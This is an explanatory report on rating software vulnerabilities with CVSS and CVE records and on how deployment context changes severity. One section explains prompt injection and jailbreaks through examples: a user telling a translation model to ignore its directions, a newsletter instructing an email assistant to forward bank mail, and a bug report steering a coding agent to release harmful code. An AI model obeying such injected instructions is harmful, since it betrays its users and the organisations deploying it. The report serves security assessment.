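# Base scores, deployment context and attack graphs in rating AI system vulnerabilities

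## Vulnerabilities, severity and AI products

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner or users have not authorised. Large programs contain many of them. The main public catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and the security engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast about 70,000 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Security teams cannot repair every flaw at once, so they use methods to decide which matter most. One method scores how severe each flaw is, first in general and then in a particular installation. Another traces how an attacker could get from one flaw to the next.

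Engineers devised both methods for ordinary software. Companies now build products around language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. The same model may answer trivia questions in one product and have access to a company's servers in another. A flaw in the model is present in every product that uses it, but the damage it can do depends a good deal on the product.

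### Severity, risk and priority

Suppose a library (ready-made code that other programs use) for resizing pictures has a bug. When a program opens a specially made picture file, whoever made the file can run their own code on that machine. A hospital uses the library on a website where patients upload photographs of their skin, and the same server holds medical records. A museum uses it on a foyer screen that shows the museum's own pictures and has no network connection.

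The vulnerability is the bug, which the hospital and the museum both have. Severity is how much harm someone could do by exploiting a vulnerability, and how easily, leaving aside how likely an attack is. This bug is severe in general, because one file is enough to take over a machine. It is much less severe in the museum, where an attacker would have to carry the file to the screen and would gain control of only that screen. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, both in general and for a particular place. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case and is meant to hold wherever the software runs. The environmental score is the base score recomputed for one installation.

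Risk combines severity with the likelihood of attack and the value of what is exposed. If criminals start sharing picture files that exploit the bug and trying them on hospitals, the hospital's risk rises even though the bug is unchanged. People often confuse risk with severity, so FIRST, the non-profit body behind the scale, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that base scores "should not be used alone to assess risk". In FIRST's view, a score that also accounts for current threats and the local environment comes much closer to risk.

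Repair priority is the order in which an organisation fixes vulnerabilities. It mostly follows risk, but it also depends on how much time and disruption each repair involves. If repairing the picture library means taking the hospital's website down overnight, the staff may reasonably start with a lesser flaw that takes five minutes to fix.

### CVE records and who scores them

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort, assigns identifiers to flaws so that people can refer to them by a common name. For example, CVE-2004-2761 covers a cryptographic method that growing computing power has made insecure. Each identifier has a CVE record. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw if known, describe the flaw in prose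 and point to at least one public reference.

The organisations that assign identifiers are called numbering authorities. Many are suppliers of the products in question, and others are open-source projects, research groups or national response teams. The authority closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If it declines, or doesn't respond within 72 hours about a flaw that is already public, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another authority to assign the identifier. A supplier therefore can't keep a flaw out of the catalogue just by ignoring it.

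The program has its own, more technical definition of a vulnerability. It requires a negative impact on confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or behaviour without permission) or availability (the system keeps working). It also mentions conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Under the program's rules, a numbering authority may not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on whether the technology is artificial intelligence.

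Few CVE records concern AI so far. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a set of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classed roughly 1.57%, or about 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two thirds of those were traditional flaws. The number of AI-related CVE records is therefore a poor guide to how many weaknesses specific to language models exist, since most of these records describe ordinary flaws in the surrounding software.

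Before CVSS, vendors and non-profit groups each had their own scales, many of them proprietary, and their scores could not be compared. Gomstyn and Jonker, in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, trace the common scale to a research project that a US government advisory council commissioned in 2003. Today the base score usually comes from the supplier or the authority that publishes the vulnerability record. The organisation running the software is responsible for adjusting that score to its own environment, because only it knows what the software is connected to.

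The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records, and for years it also gave every flaw its own severity score. In April 2026 it stopped routinely scoring flaws that the numbering authority had already scored (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST still had a backlog after completing nearly 42,000 records in a single year, its highest total. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) explains that the agency still fully analyses flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws affecting federal systems and flaws in critical software. For much of the rest, the public now has only the score that came with the record, which the product's maker often supplied.

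This information is not enough for a security team to decide what to fix first. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable argued that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists. To decide whether to deal with it first, he said, a team also needs to know whether anyone is exploiting it, whether an attacker can reach it in the team's environment, and what the organisation stands to lose.

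### How an AI product is put together

The model is only one part of an AI product. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. The developer adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Many products also fetch documents relevant to the user's question and add them to the model's input. They may also add memory, which is text kept from earlier steps or conversations. The model may also have tools, which are ordinary software it can call to search a mailbox, open a web page or run code. Each tool runs with permissions, granted by credentials such as a password or access key, that limit what it can do.

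An agent is a language model that acts through tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. For example, a user asks an email assistant when her dentist's appointment is. The model receives the system prompt, her question and any documents the product has fetched. It may reason before writing a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format that names the mailbox search and the word "dentist". Ordinary software runs the search and returns the emails it finds to the model as more text. The model then either makes another call or answers.

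The software around the model, not the model itself, accessed the mailbox. It acted on a line of the model's output, using permissions that a developer had granted beforehand. This surrounding product, with its inputs, data, tools, permissions, users and safeguards, is the model's deployment context.

A conventional program can take commands and data through separate channels. An agent is more exposed because it keeps the developer's instructions, the user's question and any email it reads in a single text, with markers between them. Wang and colleagues grade an agent's sources by trust: people generally trust the system prompt and the user's prompt, they should not trust what tools return, and fetched documents and training data fall somewhere in between. Nothing in the way the model processes the text enforces these grades.

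### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to instruct it. In a direct injection, the author types the text into the product. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app whose system prompt tells the model to translate English into French. A user types a request to ignore those directions and answer with a taunt, and the model complies.

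In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file. The attacker is not the user, and the user may never see the instructions, because the model can read text hidden from people, such as white letters on a white page. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with the indirect form. Thirty of the 37 covered attacks meant to compromise integrity, usually by hijacking what the model was doing, and only four covered attacks meant to obtain confidential data.

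The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website passes it on to the database. Developers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately. Language models offer no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or a piece of one. He thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

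If the NCSC is right, the owner of a product with a confusable model will often have to live with the flaw and decide what the model can access. A sound estimate of severity helps with that decision. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One made a good case against long debates over priority, but it applies only to flaws that can be repaired. He argued that engineers can spend more time deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to repair it, so they should automate the repair.

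A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The person using the jailbreak may be the product's only user. Prompt injection, by contrast, takes control of the model from someone who has authority over it, and the text it gets the model to produce may be harmless in itself, such as a command to forward an email.

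Writers do not always distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, and the software developer Simon Willison objected. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the root causes of vulnerabilities, has an entry for prompt injection but cautions that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and need a different entry. The CVE rules advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A model's trained refusals look very much like such a technique, so a jailbreak may not get a CVE record, while an injection that leaks the contents of a mailbox would.

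### One flaw in three products

A hypothetical model has one known flaw. When someone asks it to summarise a text in which an outsider has hidden an instruction, it obeys that instruction in 20% of attempts. Security researchers call this figure the attack success rate. Three companies build the model into their products, and for comparison the rate is the same in all three.

(a) The first product is a public question-answering chatbot with no tools. Hidden text enters its input when a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary. If the model follows instructions in that text, the summary may contain a falsehood or a link to a fraudulent shop. That can hurt a reader who believes it, but the chatbot can only show text to the person who asked.

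(b) The second is an email assistant that can read a mailbox and send mail. Anyone who knows the address can send text that the model will read. An attacker could add an instruction at the bottom of a newsletter to forward the latest email from the bank to a stranger. The owner would only have to ask for a summary of the morning's email to trigger it.

(c) The third is a coding agent with credentials for a company's code repository and for the deployment system, which puts new code into live service. The agent reads bug reports written by outsiders. An instruction in one of them could lead it to add a harmful line of code to the company's software and release it to all the company's customers.

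The split between general and local severity is harder to apply when the flaw is in a model. A reasonable worst case was easy to name for the picture library, because running code gives an attacker much the same power on any machine. With the model, the worst that can follow from the 20% depends on tools that somebody else attached later. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* concludes that the vulnerability nearly always belongs to the application, with deliberately poisoned models as the one possible exception. The CVE Program's working group on AI similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models. But a company about to build a fourth product on this model would surely want to know about the 20% before choosing the tools.

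The other question is whether analysts can model an attack on the email assistant as they model a route through a computer network. For networks, they draw attack graphs, which link each step open to an attacker to the conditions it needs and the conditions it creates, and they rank flaws by the routes those flaws open. Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys argued for this approach at the CVE forum, saying that one weakness can become more significant in combination with others and that vulnerability records should capture such chains better. The email assistant contains such a chain, which runs from the newsletter to the model, then to the mailbox search and out through the send function. However, the search and the send function work exactly as their developers intended, and the link that fails is a model that follows the stranger's instructions one time in five. Nothing in the model's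 code shows when it will do so.

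## How CVSS computes base and environmental scores

An analyst scores a flaw with CVSS by choosing a value from a short list for each of several properties, called metrics. One metric, for example, records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or has to touch the machine. A published procedure converts these values into the base score. For the environmental score, the organisation that runs the software changes some of the values and repeats the conversion.

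Two versions of CVSS are in use. FIRST published version 3.1 in 2019, as Help Net Security's *CVSS 3.1* (2019) reported, and version 4.0 in November 2023. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supports version 4.0, but some tools do not yet. GitLab's *CVSS 4.0 support*, a planning entry for a software development platform, describes a product that reads only the older scores. Version 3.1 has less careful definitions than version 4.0, but anyone can work through its formula by hand.

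### The base metrics

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of version 4.0, defines eleven base metrics. Five concern how an attacker exploits the flaw. Six measure the harm, three for the system that contains the flaw and three for any other affected systems.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where an attacker can attack from | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
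| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must defeat a defence built into the system | Low, High |
| Attack requirements (AT) | Whether the attack depends on other conditions in how the system runs | None, Present |
| Privileges required (PR) | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None, Passive, Active |
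| Vulnerable system impact (VC, VI, VA) | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the system with the flaw | High, Low, None |
| Subsequent system impact (SC, SI, SA) | The same three losses in other systems | High, Low, None |

A Network flaw is one that an attacker can reach across one or more routers, possibly from anywhere on the internet. For an Adjacent flaw, the attacker must be on the same local network or within short radio range, as with Bluetooth. An attacker can exploit a Local flaw at the keyboard or by tricking another person into opening a malicious document. How the document arrived doesn't matter, so a flaw in a word processor is Local even if the file came from a website, but a flaw in the browser that received the file is Network.

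Attack complexity and attack requirements both describe obstacles to an attack. Complexity is High when the attacker must get past a defence, such as one that shuffles the layout of a program's memory, or must obtain a secret, such as an encryption key. Requirements are Present when the obstacle is a by-product of how the system runs. The usual example is a race condition, where the attack works only if events happen in a particular order. Version 3.1 had one complexity metric for both.

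Neither version has a metric for how often an attack succeeds. In version 4.0, FIRST explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes from attack complexity. A race condition that an attacker exploits successfully one time in five therefore gets the same attack complexity value as one that he exploits successfully one time in a thousand. Similarly, if a model obeys hidden instructions in a fifth of attempts, no metric records that rate.

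The privileges metric counts only access the attacker must already have, so an account that anyone can open for free doesn't count. User interaction is Passive if the victim only does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page that the attacker has altered. It is Active if the victim must take a deliberate step, such as dismissing a security warning.

For the impact metrics, High means a total loss, or a partial loss with direct and serious consequences. For example, stealing only the administrator's password counts as High for confidentiality. Analysts count only what the attacker gains through the flaw. If the attacker could already read a file and can now also change it, the impact is on integrity alone. Availability refers to the service, not its data, so FIRST treats deleting every page of a website while the server keeps running as harm to integrity.

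The analyst must also decide where one system ends and the next begins. A database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the speaker's system. If a flaw in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) lets an attacker delete files on the real computer, the real computer is a subsequent system. When a flaw in a website affects visitors' browsers, the browsers are subsequent systems too. But when a malicious file takes over a simple PDF reader and damages other files on the same computer, FIRST counts no impact on a subsequent system, because the PDF reader has no security domain of its own.

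Analysts write their choices as a line of abbreviations called a vector string. For example, AV:N means that the attack vector is Network, and PR:L means that the attacker needs low privileges. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector string with it.

### What a reasonable worst case includes

The supplier of a library can't know every program that will use it. FIRST addresses this with an example much like the picture library in the hospital and the museum. An analyst who scores an image-conversion library by itself should assume that programs accept pictures from strangers over a network and pass them to the library unchecked. If the library might run with normal or high privileges, the analyst should assume high privileges. The published score should explain these assumptions where possible.

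A product that contains the library then needs its own score. If the product opens only local files, the attack vector becomes Local. If it never calls the faulty function, its score is 0. FIRST also lets a supplier publish several base scores for one flaw when the flaw behaves differently on different versions or operating systems. A supplier that publishes only one score must publish the highest.

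The analyst also assumes that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly, as well as the target's general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, the analyst assumes that the system is in it. This can push a score far above what the software's developers consider sensible. In *CVSS is dead to us*, the lead developer of curl, a file transfer tool, complained that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had given a score of 9.1 to a flaw that his team had rated as low because it needed special circumstances. The assumption about configurations may explain some of the gap, though hardly all of it.

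However, analysts should count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. Suppose a web server reveals its administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. FIRST would record only a serious loss of confidentiality, since nobody knows whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. If the same password leaks to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, that person can log in as the administrator, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all High. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the scenario to score as a plausible, high-impact one that fits how people typically deploy the software. If a component has no typical deployment, the choice of scenario depends largely on the analyst's judgment.

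CVSS rates flaws one at a time, but FIRST offers guidance on scoring chains. Suppose flaw B lets a stranger on the internet run code with little effect, and flaw A lets a local user take over the machine. An attacker can use B to become a local user and then use A. The analyst may score the chain by combining B's ease of exploitation with A's impact, and should list both flaws and their separate scores. The analyst must already know about the chain, because CVSS includes no method for finding one.

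### Threat and environmental metrics

The organisation that runs the software can add one threat metric and two kinds of environmental metric to the supplier's base values. The threat metric, exploit maturity, records whether attackers are already using the flaw, someone has published working attack code, or neither has been reported.

The security requirements express how much the organisation needs confidentiality, integrity and availability from the affected system. Each can be Low, Medium or High. High means a loss would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or people connected with it, and Low means the harm would be limited. FIRST's guide for consumers gives the example of a screen showing a cafeteria's menu. All three requirements are Low because the menu is public, a wrong menu does little harm, and people can ask the staff what is for lunch if the screen fails.

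The operator can use the modified base metrics to override the supplier's values one by one. If the supplier set the attack vector to Network but the machine sits on an isolated network, the operator can set the modified attack vector to Adjacent. Overrides can also raise a score, for example when a function normally requires an administrator's password but the operator has configured it to let anybody in.

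Version 4.0 adds a value called Safety, which ranks above High, to two of the modified metrics, the integrity and availability of subsequent systems. It applies when exploiting the flaw could predictably cause major injury to at least one person, or worse. The supplier cannot use it in the base score. That seems right, because the same controller might run a fountain or a hospital pump, and the supplier may not know which.

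FIRST introduced labels in version 4.0 to show which of these inputs went into a score. CVSS-B uses base metrics only, CVSS-BT adds the threat metric, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE has all three. The labels matter because version 4.0 sets any missing threat or environmental value to the worst case. A CVSS-B score is therefore calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw and all three security requirements were High. FIRST estimates that only 3 to 5% of flaws with CVE identifiers have known exploits.

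CVSS version 3.1 treats an undefined security requirement as Medium, while version 4.0 treats it as High. An operator can therefore raise a version 3.1 score by setting a requirement to High, but setting requirements in version 4.0 can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

### The version 3.1 formula, worked by hand

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics, with no attack requirements metric and a single set of three impact metrics. The scope metric records whether the harm crosses a security boundary into another component. The FIRST specification for that version assigns a number to every value.

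| Metric | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.85 for Network, 0.62 for Adjacent, 0.55 for Local, 0.2 for Physical |
| Attack complexity | 0.77 for Low, 0.44 for High |
| Privileges required (scope unchanged) | 0.85 for None, 0.62 for Low, 0.27 for High |
| User interaction | 0.85 for None, 0.62 for Required |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact | 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low, 0 for None |
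| Security requirements | 1.5 for High, 1 for Medium, 0.5 for Low |

When the scope is unchanged, the base score comes from four equations, in which C, I and A are the numbers for the three impacts:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

ISS stands for impact sub-score. Each further loss adds less to it than the one before. If the impact is zero, the whole score is zero. When the scope changes, the impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15. The values for low and high privileges also rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before the cap is applied.

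For the environmental score, the operator's values replace the supplier's, and each impact is multiplied by its security requirement:

MISS = 1 − (1 − CR × C) × (1 − IR × I) × (1 − AR × A), capped at 0.915

The modified impact sub-score (MISS) then replaces ISS. When the scope changes, the last term of the impact equation also changes slightly, to 3.25 × (MISS × 0.9731 − 0.02)^13. Up to three multipliers for threat information can follow, each equal to 1 if left blank.

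For example, a flaw might let anyone on the internet read everything a server holds, without a password or anyone's help, but not change or stop anything. Its vector has a Network attack vector and Low attack complexity, with no privileges or user interaction required and the scope unchanged (written S:U). The confidentiality impact is High, and the other two impacts are None. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. Because the flaw affects only confidentiality, ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1, or 0.56. Two operators then enter different confidentiality requirements and change nothing else.

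| Step | Base score | Low requirement | High requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS or MISS | 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 | 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.84 |
| Impact (× 6.42) | 3.595 | 1.798 | 5.393 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.887 | 3.887 |
| Sum | 7.482 | 5.685 | 9.280 |
| Score after rounding up | 7.5 | 5.7 | 9.3 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same equations, and readers can check the results by entering the vector in FIRST's online calculator with CR:L or CR:H added. FIRST rates scores of 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. This flaw gets all three ratings, depending only on how important it is to the owner to keep the secrets confidential.

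Requirements have less effect on a flaw that does every kind of harm. The bug in the picture library, which gives an attacker full control of the machine, has a base score of 9.8. With all three requirements Low, as they would be for the museum's screen, MISS is 0.627 and the score is still 8.0, because the requirements scale only the impact and the exploitability part still describes an attacker on the internet. To lower the score further, the museum has to record that an attacker must come to the screen in person. Changing the attack vector to Physical cuts exploitability from 3.887 to 0.915, and the score falls to 5.0. The hospital can't raise its score by declaring high requirements, because the cap on MISS keeps it at 9.8.

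### How version 4.0 ranks vectors

Version 4.0 has no such formula. Its base, threat and environmental metrics allow 15,116,544 combinations of values, called vectors, but there are only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. Volunteers could not compare all the vectors, so FIRST's CVSS committee sorted them into 270 sets of roughly similar severity, called MacroVectors.

The sets come from five groupings of metrics. Attack vector, privileges and user interaction together have three levels, and the top level is for flaws anyone can exploit over a network without privileges or help from a user. Complexity and requirements together have two levels, impact on the vulnerable system combined with the security requirements has five, impact on subsequent systems has three, and exploit maturity has three. This gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 sets. Only a flaw marked with the Safety value can reach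 the top level for subsequent systems, so no flaw reaches it on base metrics alone.

Experts then compared the sets in pairs and said which was more severe. The committee ranked the sets with Elo, the method that rates chess players from their wins and losses, treating each comparison as a match. To keep the familiar bands, five of the committee's more than thirty members marked where in this ranking Medium became High and High became Critical, and the committee averaged their answers. Within each band, software grouped sets with similar Elo ratings and gave them the available scores.

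The most severe vector in a set gets the set's full score. Others get a little less, by interpolation:

Score = score of the set − average of [gap to the next set down × steps from the top of the set ÷ depth of the set]

The average covers the five groupings, except any that have no lower set. A step changes one metric by one value, such as from High to Low, and the depth is the largest number of steps between the top and bottom of the set.

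In the consumer guide, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3. If a firewall shuts out the wider internet, the attack vector becomes Adjacent, which moves the flaw's overall vector into a less severe set and lowers the score to 8.7. If only someone at the device's console can reach it, the overall vector is in that same set but one step below the top, and the score is 8.6. Another of FIRST's examples involves a flaw in a database that already required an account. Moving that system behind a firewall lowers the score only from 5.1 to 4.9, because the overall vector stays in its original set. The same precaution can therefore lower a score by 0.6 points or 0.2, depending on where the boundaries between sets fall.

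Threat information can lower a score more in version 4.0 than in version 3.1. Version 3.1 multiplies a score by 0.91 when there is no exploit, so the 7.5 in the worked example would drop to 6.9. In one of the consumer guide's version 4.0 examples, a score of 5.4 drops to 2.0 when nobody has reported an exploit.

### Overriding every base metric

Both versions of CVSS calculate the environmental score from the operator's value for each metric, or the supplier's value if the operator has entered none. The base score is not an input, although the name "environmental score" suggests a correction to it.

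If a company overrides every base metric, its environmental score does not depend on the supplier's base score. Suppose two suppliers ship the same flawed component. One publishes the version 3.1 vector from the worked example, with a base score of 7.5. The other publishes AV:L/AC:H/PR:H/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N, with a base score of 1.8. A company that uses the component on an internal network examines it and overrides all eight metrics. It decides that an attacker must be on the neighbouring network, faces no other obstacle and can read everything, but cannot change or stop anything. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 2.835, and impact is 3.595. The environmental score is 6.5, whichever supplier the company bought from. The same would be true in version 4.0, where the company would have eleven metrics to override.

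The base score is best understood as a set of default answers for operators who have no better information. Operators usually need some of these defaults. For example, a company can see that its server is behind a firewall, but it may be unable to tell whether the attack needs a password unless the supplier explains it.

An organisation that overrides metrics is also assessing its own work. FIRST does not list which safeguards justify which changes, and leaves that to the organisation and perhaps its auditor. The consumer guide combines safeguards to bring its 9.3 flaw down to 1.0. FIRST recommends checking that the safeguards work before taking credit for them, which is worth doing when they can lower a score that much.

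### Arithmetic on ordered categories

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) objected in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that CVSS does arithmetic on ordinal categories, which have an order but no defined distances between them. Network is worse than Adjacent and Adjacent is worse than Local, but the definitions don't establish by how much. Someone has to supply those distances before the categories can be multiplied and added.

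Small changes to the distances between None, Low and High can reverse a ranking, even if their order stays the same. The flaw from the worked example, which exposes every secret, scores 7.5. Another flaw is just as easy to exploit but causes a Low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With Low set at 0.22, this second flaw has an ISS of 0.525 and scores 7.3. If Low were 0.25, its ISS would be 0.578 and it would score 7.6, ranking above the first. Whether a complete leak is worse than three partial losses is a question about values, and CVSS users accept an answer to it, without having to argue for it, when they use 0.22.

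To develop the version 3.1 formula, FIRST's committee assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it matched. The committee accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a combination that the experts considered High could score from 6.6 to 9.3. The formula therefore approximates the judgment of a group of experts. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues evaluated how well it captured the opinion of its maintainers. Even a perfect match would show only that the formula reproduces their opinion, which could itself be wrong about harm.

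Version 4.0 addressed much of the objection. Experts now compare whole sets of vectors directly, so nobody has to assign Adjacent a number to use in multiplication. The interpolation still does some arithmetic on ordered categories, since it treats the step from Network to Adjacent as equal to the step from Adjacent to Local, but FIRST intends these adjustments to be smaller than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. A more lasting difficulty is that Elo ratings predict how often an expert would call one set worse than another, not how much worse it is. A wide gap means that experts would nearly always agree, but they might agree just as readily about a small difference in harm as about a large one, so a score of 8 should not be read as twice as bad as a 4.

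A single score also doesn't show what kind of harm a flaw does. Aitel (2019) drew attention to an earlier critique from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, and the title is a fair joke about this loss of information. In version 3.1, a flaw that only leaks data and an equally exploitable flaw that only crashes the server both score 7.5. For an owner with a low confidentiality requirement, the leak's score drops to 5.7 while the crash's score stays at 7.5. Working this out requires the vector, because the two flaws have the same base score.

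### Severity mistaken for risk

The critics also object to how people use the score. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, Manion and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon think too many organisations use base scores to determine their risk. Manion listed himself as a contributor to CVSS and a member of its committee in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017).

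FIRST agrees that this is a misuse, and its main remedy is the labels in version 4.0. The label "CVSS-B 9.3" shows readers that the score doesn't account for the local environment. But it doesn't supply the missing information. For that, FIRST's consumer guide recommends an inventory of the organisation's systems, which somebody has to keep up to date. The security company Root Evidence would abolish the base score because, it argues, auditors and dashboards have made it a target. Abolishing it would remove the temptation to treat it that way, but operators would also lose the default answers it provides. With tens of thousands of new flaws a year, few of them could assess every metric themselves.

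Some of the critics built an alternative that doesn't use a score. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an organisation follows a decision tree, answering questions about a flaw to arrive at a course of action. Because the answers stay as categories, nobody has to multiply them. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group where Manion worked, now describes SSVC as a complement to CVSS, not a replacement. The group has also turned version 4.0's groupings of metrics into decision tables, so that an organisation can use the supplier's vector without the score.

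## How far context changes ratings of ordinary software

Calculating an environmental score takes work, so it is worth doing only if local facts often change a rating and somebody can find those facts. FIRST's worked examples show that a score can change a lot, but not how often this happens in real systems or whether the people who make the adjustments get them right.

### Re-grading 9,967 cloud findings

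Many companies rent servers and storage from a cloud provider such as Amazon. They often run security products that check each rented item, called a resource, against a list of rules. When a resource breaks a rule, the product reports a finding with a grade such as HIGH, and the grades largely determine which findings staff deal with first. These grades aren't CVSS scores, and findings may concern careless settings as well as bugs. But the vendor grades each rule in advance, without knowing where the resource sits, so the grades have the same weakness as a base score used alone.

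Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, looked at 599 of these rules, which had produced 99,073 findings. Each rule gave the same grade every time. They then had an AI agent investigate the surroundings of 9,967 HIGH findings, from two commercial products in eight working environments, and grade each finding again. The agent lowered 58.5% of the grades and raised 16.6%, so 75.1% changed in total.

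One of their examples is a security group, a list of the network traffic a cloud server will accept. A rule had flagged the group as HIGH because it let any address connect to an administration port. The agent's hypothesis was that an attacker on the internet would use this opening to reach a service behind it. The agent looked up what the group was attached to and found only internal load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. An attacker already inside the network could still get through, so the agent lowered the finding only one level, to MEDIUM.

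The agent also had to follow rules about evidence. A fact counted only if the agent had observed it and it affected how an attacker would exploit the problem. Encrypting stored files, for example, doesn't help if the storage is open to the public, because anyone allowed to read a file receives it decrypted. A search that returned nothing didn't count as evidence of safety, since the data may not have been collected. To lower a grade, the agent needed one observed fact that offset the problem. To raise one, it needed evidence that the problem was worse in this environment, and it had to check that no firewall or similar safeguard blocked the attack. If the evidence met neither standard, the agent kept the vendor's grade.

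These standards are sensible, since a tool that lowers grades too readily can hide a real danger and one that raises them too readily can waste people's time. But they make lowering easier than raising, which probably explains part of the gap between 58.5% and 16.6%. Findings that start at HIGH also have little room to rise, since there is only one level above.

For 4,772 of the re-graded findings, the deciding fact could be confirmed through the cloud provider's own interface. These facts fell into six categories.

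| Deciding fact | Share of findings | Usual effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The resource is attached to nothing | 32.3% | Lower |
| Nobody can reach it from the internet | 25.4% | Lower |
| It really is exposed to the public | 19.4% | Higher |
| No live service runs behind it | 12.4% | Lower |
| It accepts traffic only from specific sources | 7.5% | Lower |
| A block on the whole account cancels the problem | 3.0% | Lower |

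An operator could enter most of these facts in CVSS by changing the attack vector or an impact value. They are also rather simple. For example, a firewall rule that is not attached to anything plainly has no effect on security.

Of the 138 rules behind these findings, 62 produced some findings that the agent lowered and others that it raised. For 57 of those 62, this happened within a single environment. In one case, the agent lowered a finding about a vulnerable software package because the service containing it had no running copies. Elsewhere it raised a finding from the same rule to CRITICAL because the service was running and using the package. Neither a better grade from the vendor nor a single adjustment across a company's whole network could fix this. The researchers didn't run the agent twice to check whether it would repeat its verdicts, so erratic judgment could also explain why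 grades moved in both directions. But the facts it relied on do seem to have differed between resources.

The researchers checked those facts by querying the cloud provider directly instead of the database that the agent had used. Of the deciding facts they could check, 99.4% matched the live systems. If every fact they couldn't check was wrong, the figure would be 81.8%. The check covered findings from only one of the two products, on five types of resource.

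It also tested only the facts. Anyone can easily confirm that a service is running no copies, but deciding whether that justifies lowering a grade by one level or by two takes judgment, since someone could start the service again tomorrow. The researchers also didn't measure how often the agent missed a fact that should have changed a grade. They had no records of attacks, so they couldn't say whether attackers exploited the raised findings more often than the lowered ones. They studied only HIGH findings, so they couldn't say how many MEDIUM or LOW ones deserved a higher grade. Both researchers work for Sola Security, a vendor with a commercial interest in showing that fixed grades are inadequate.

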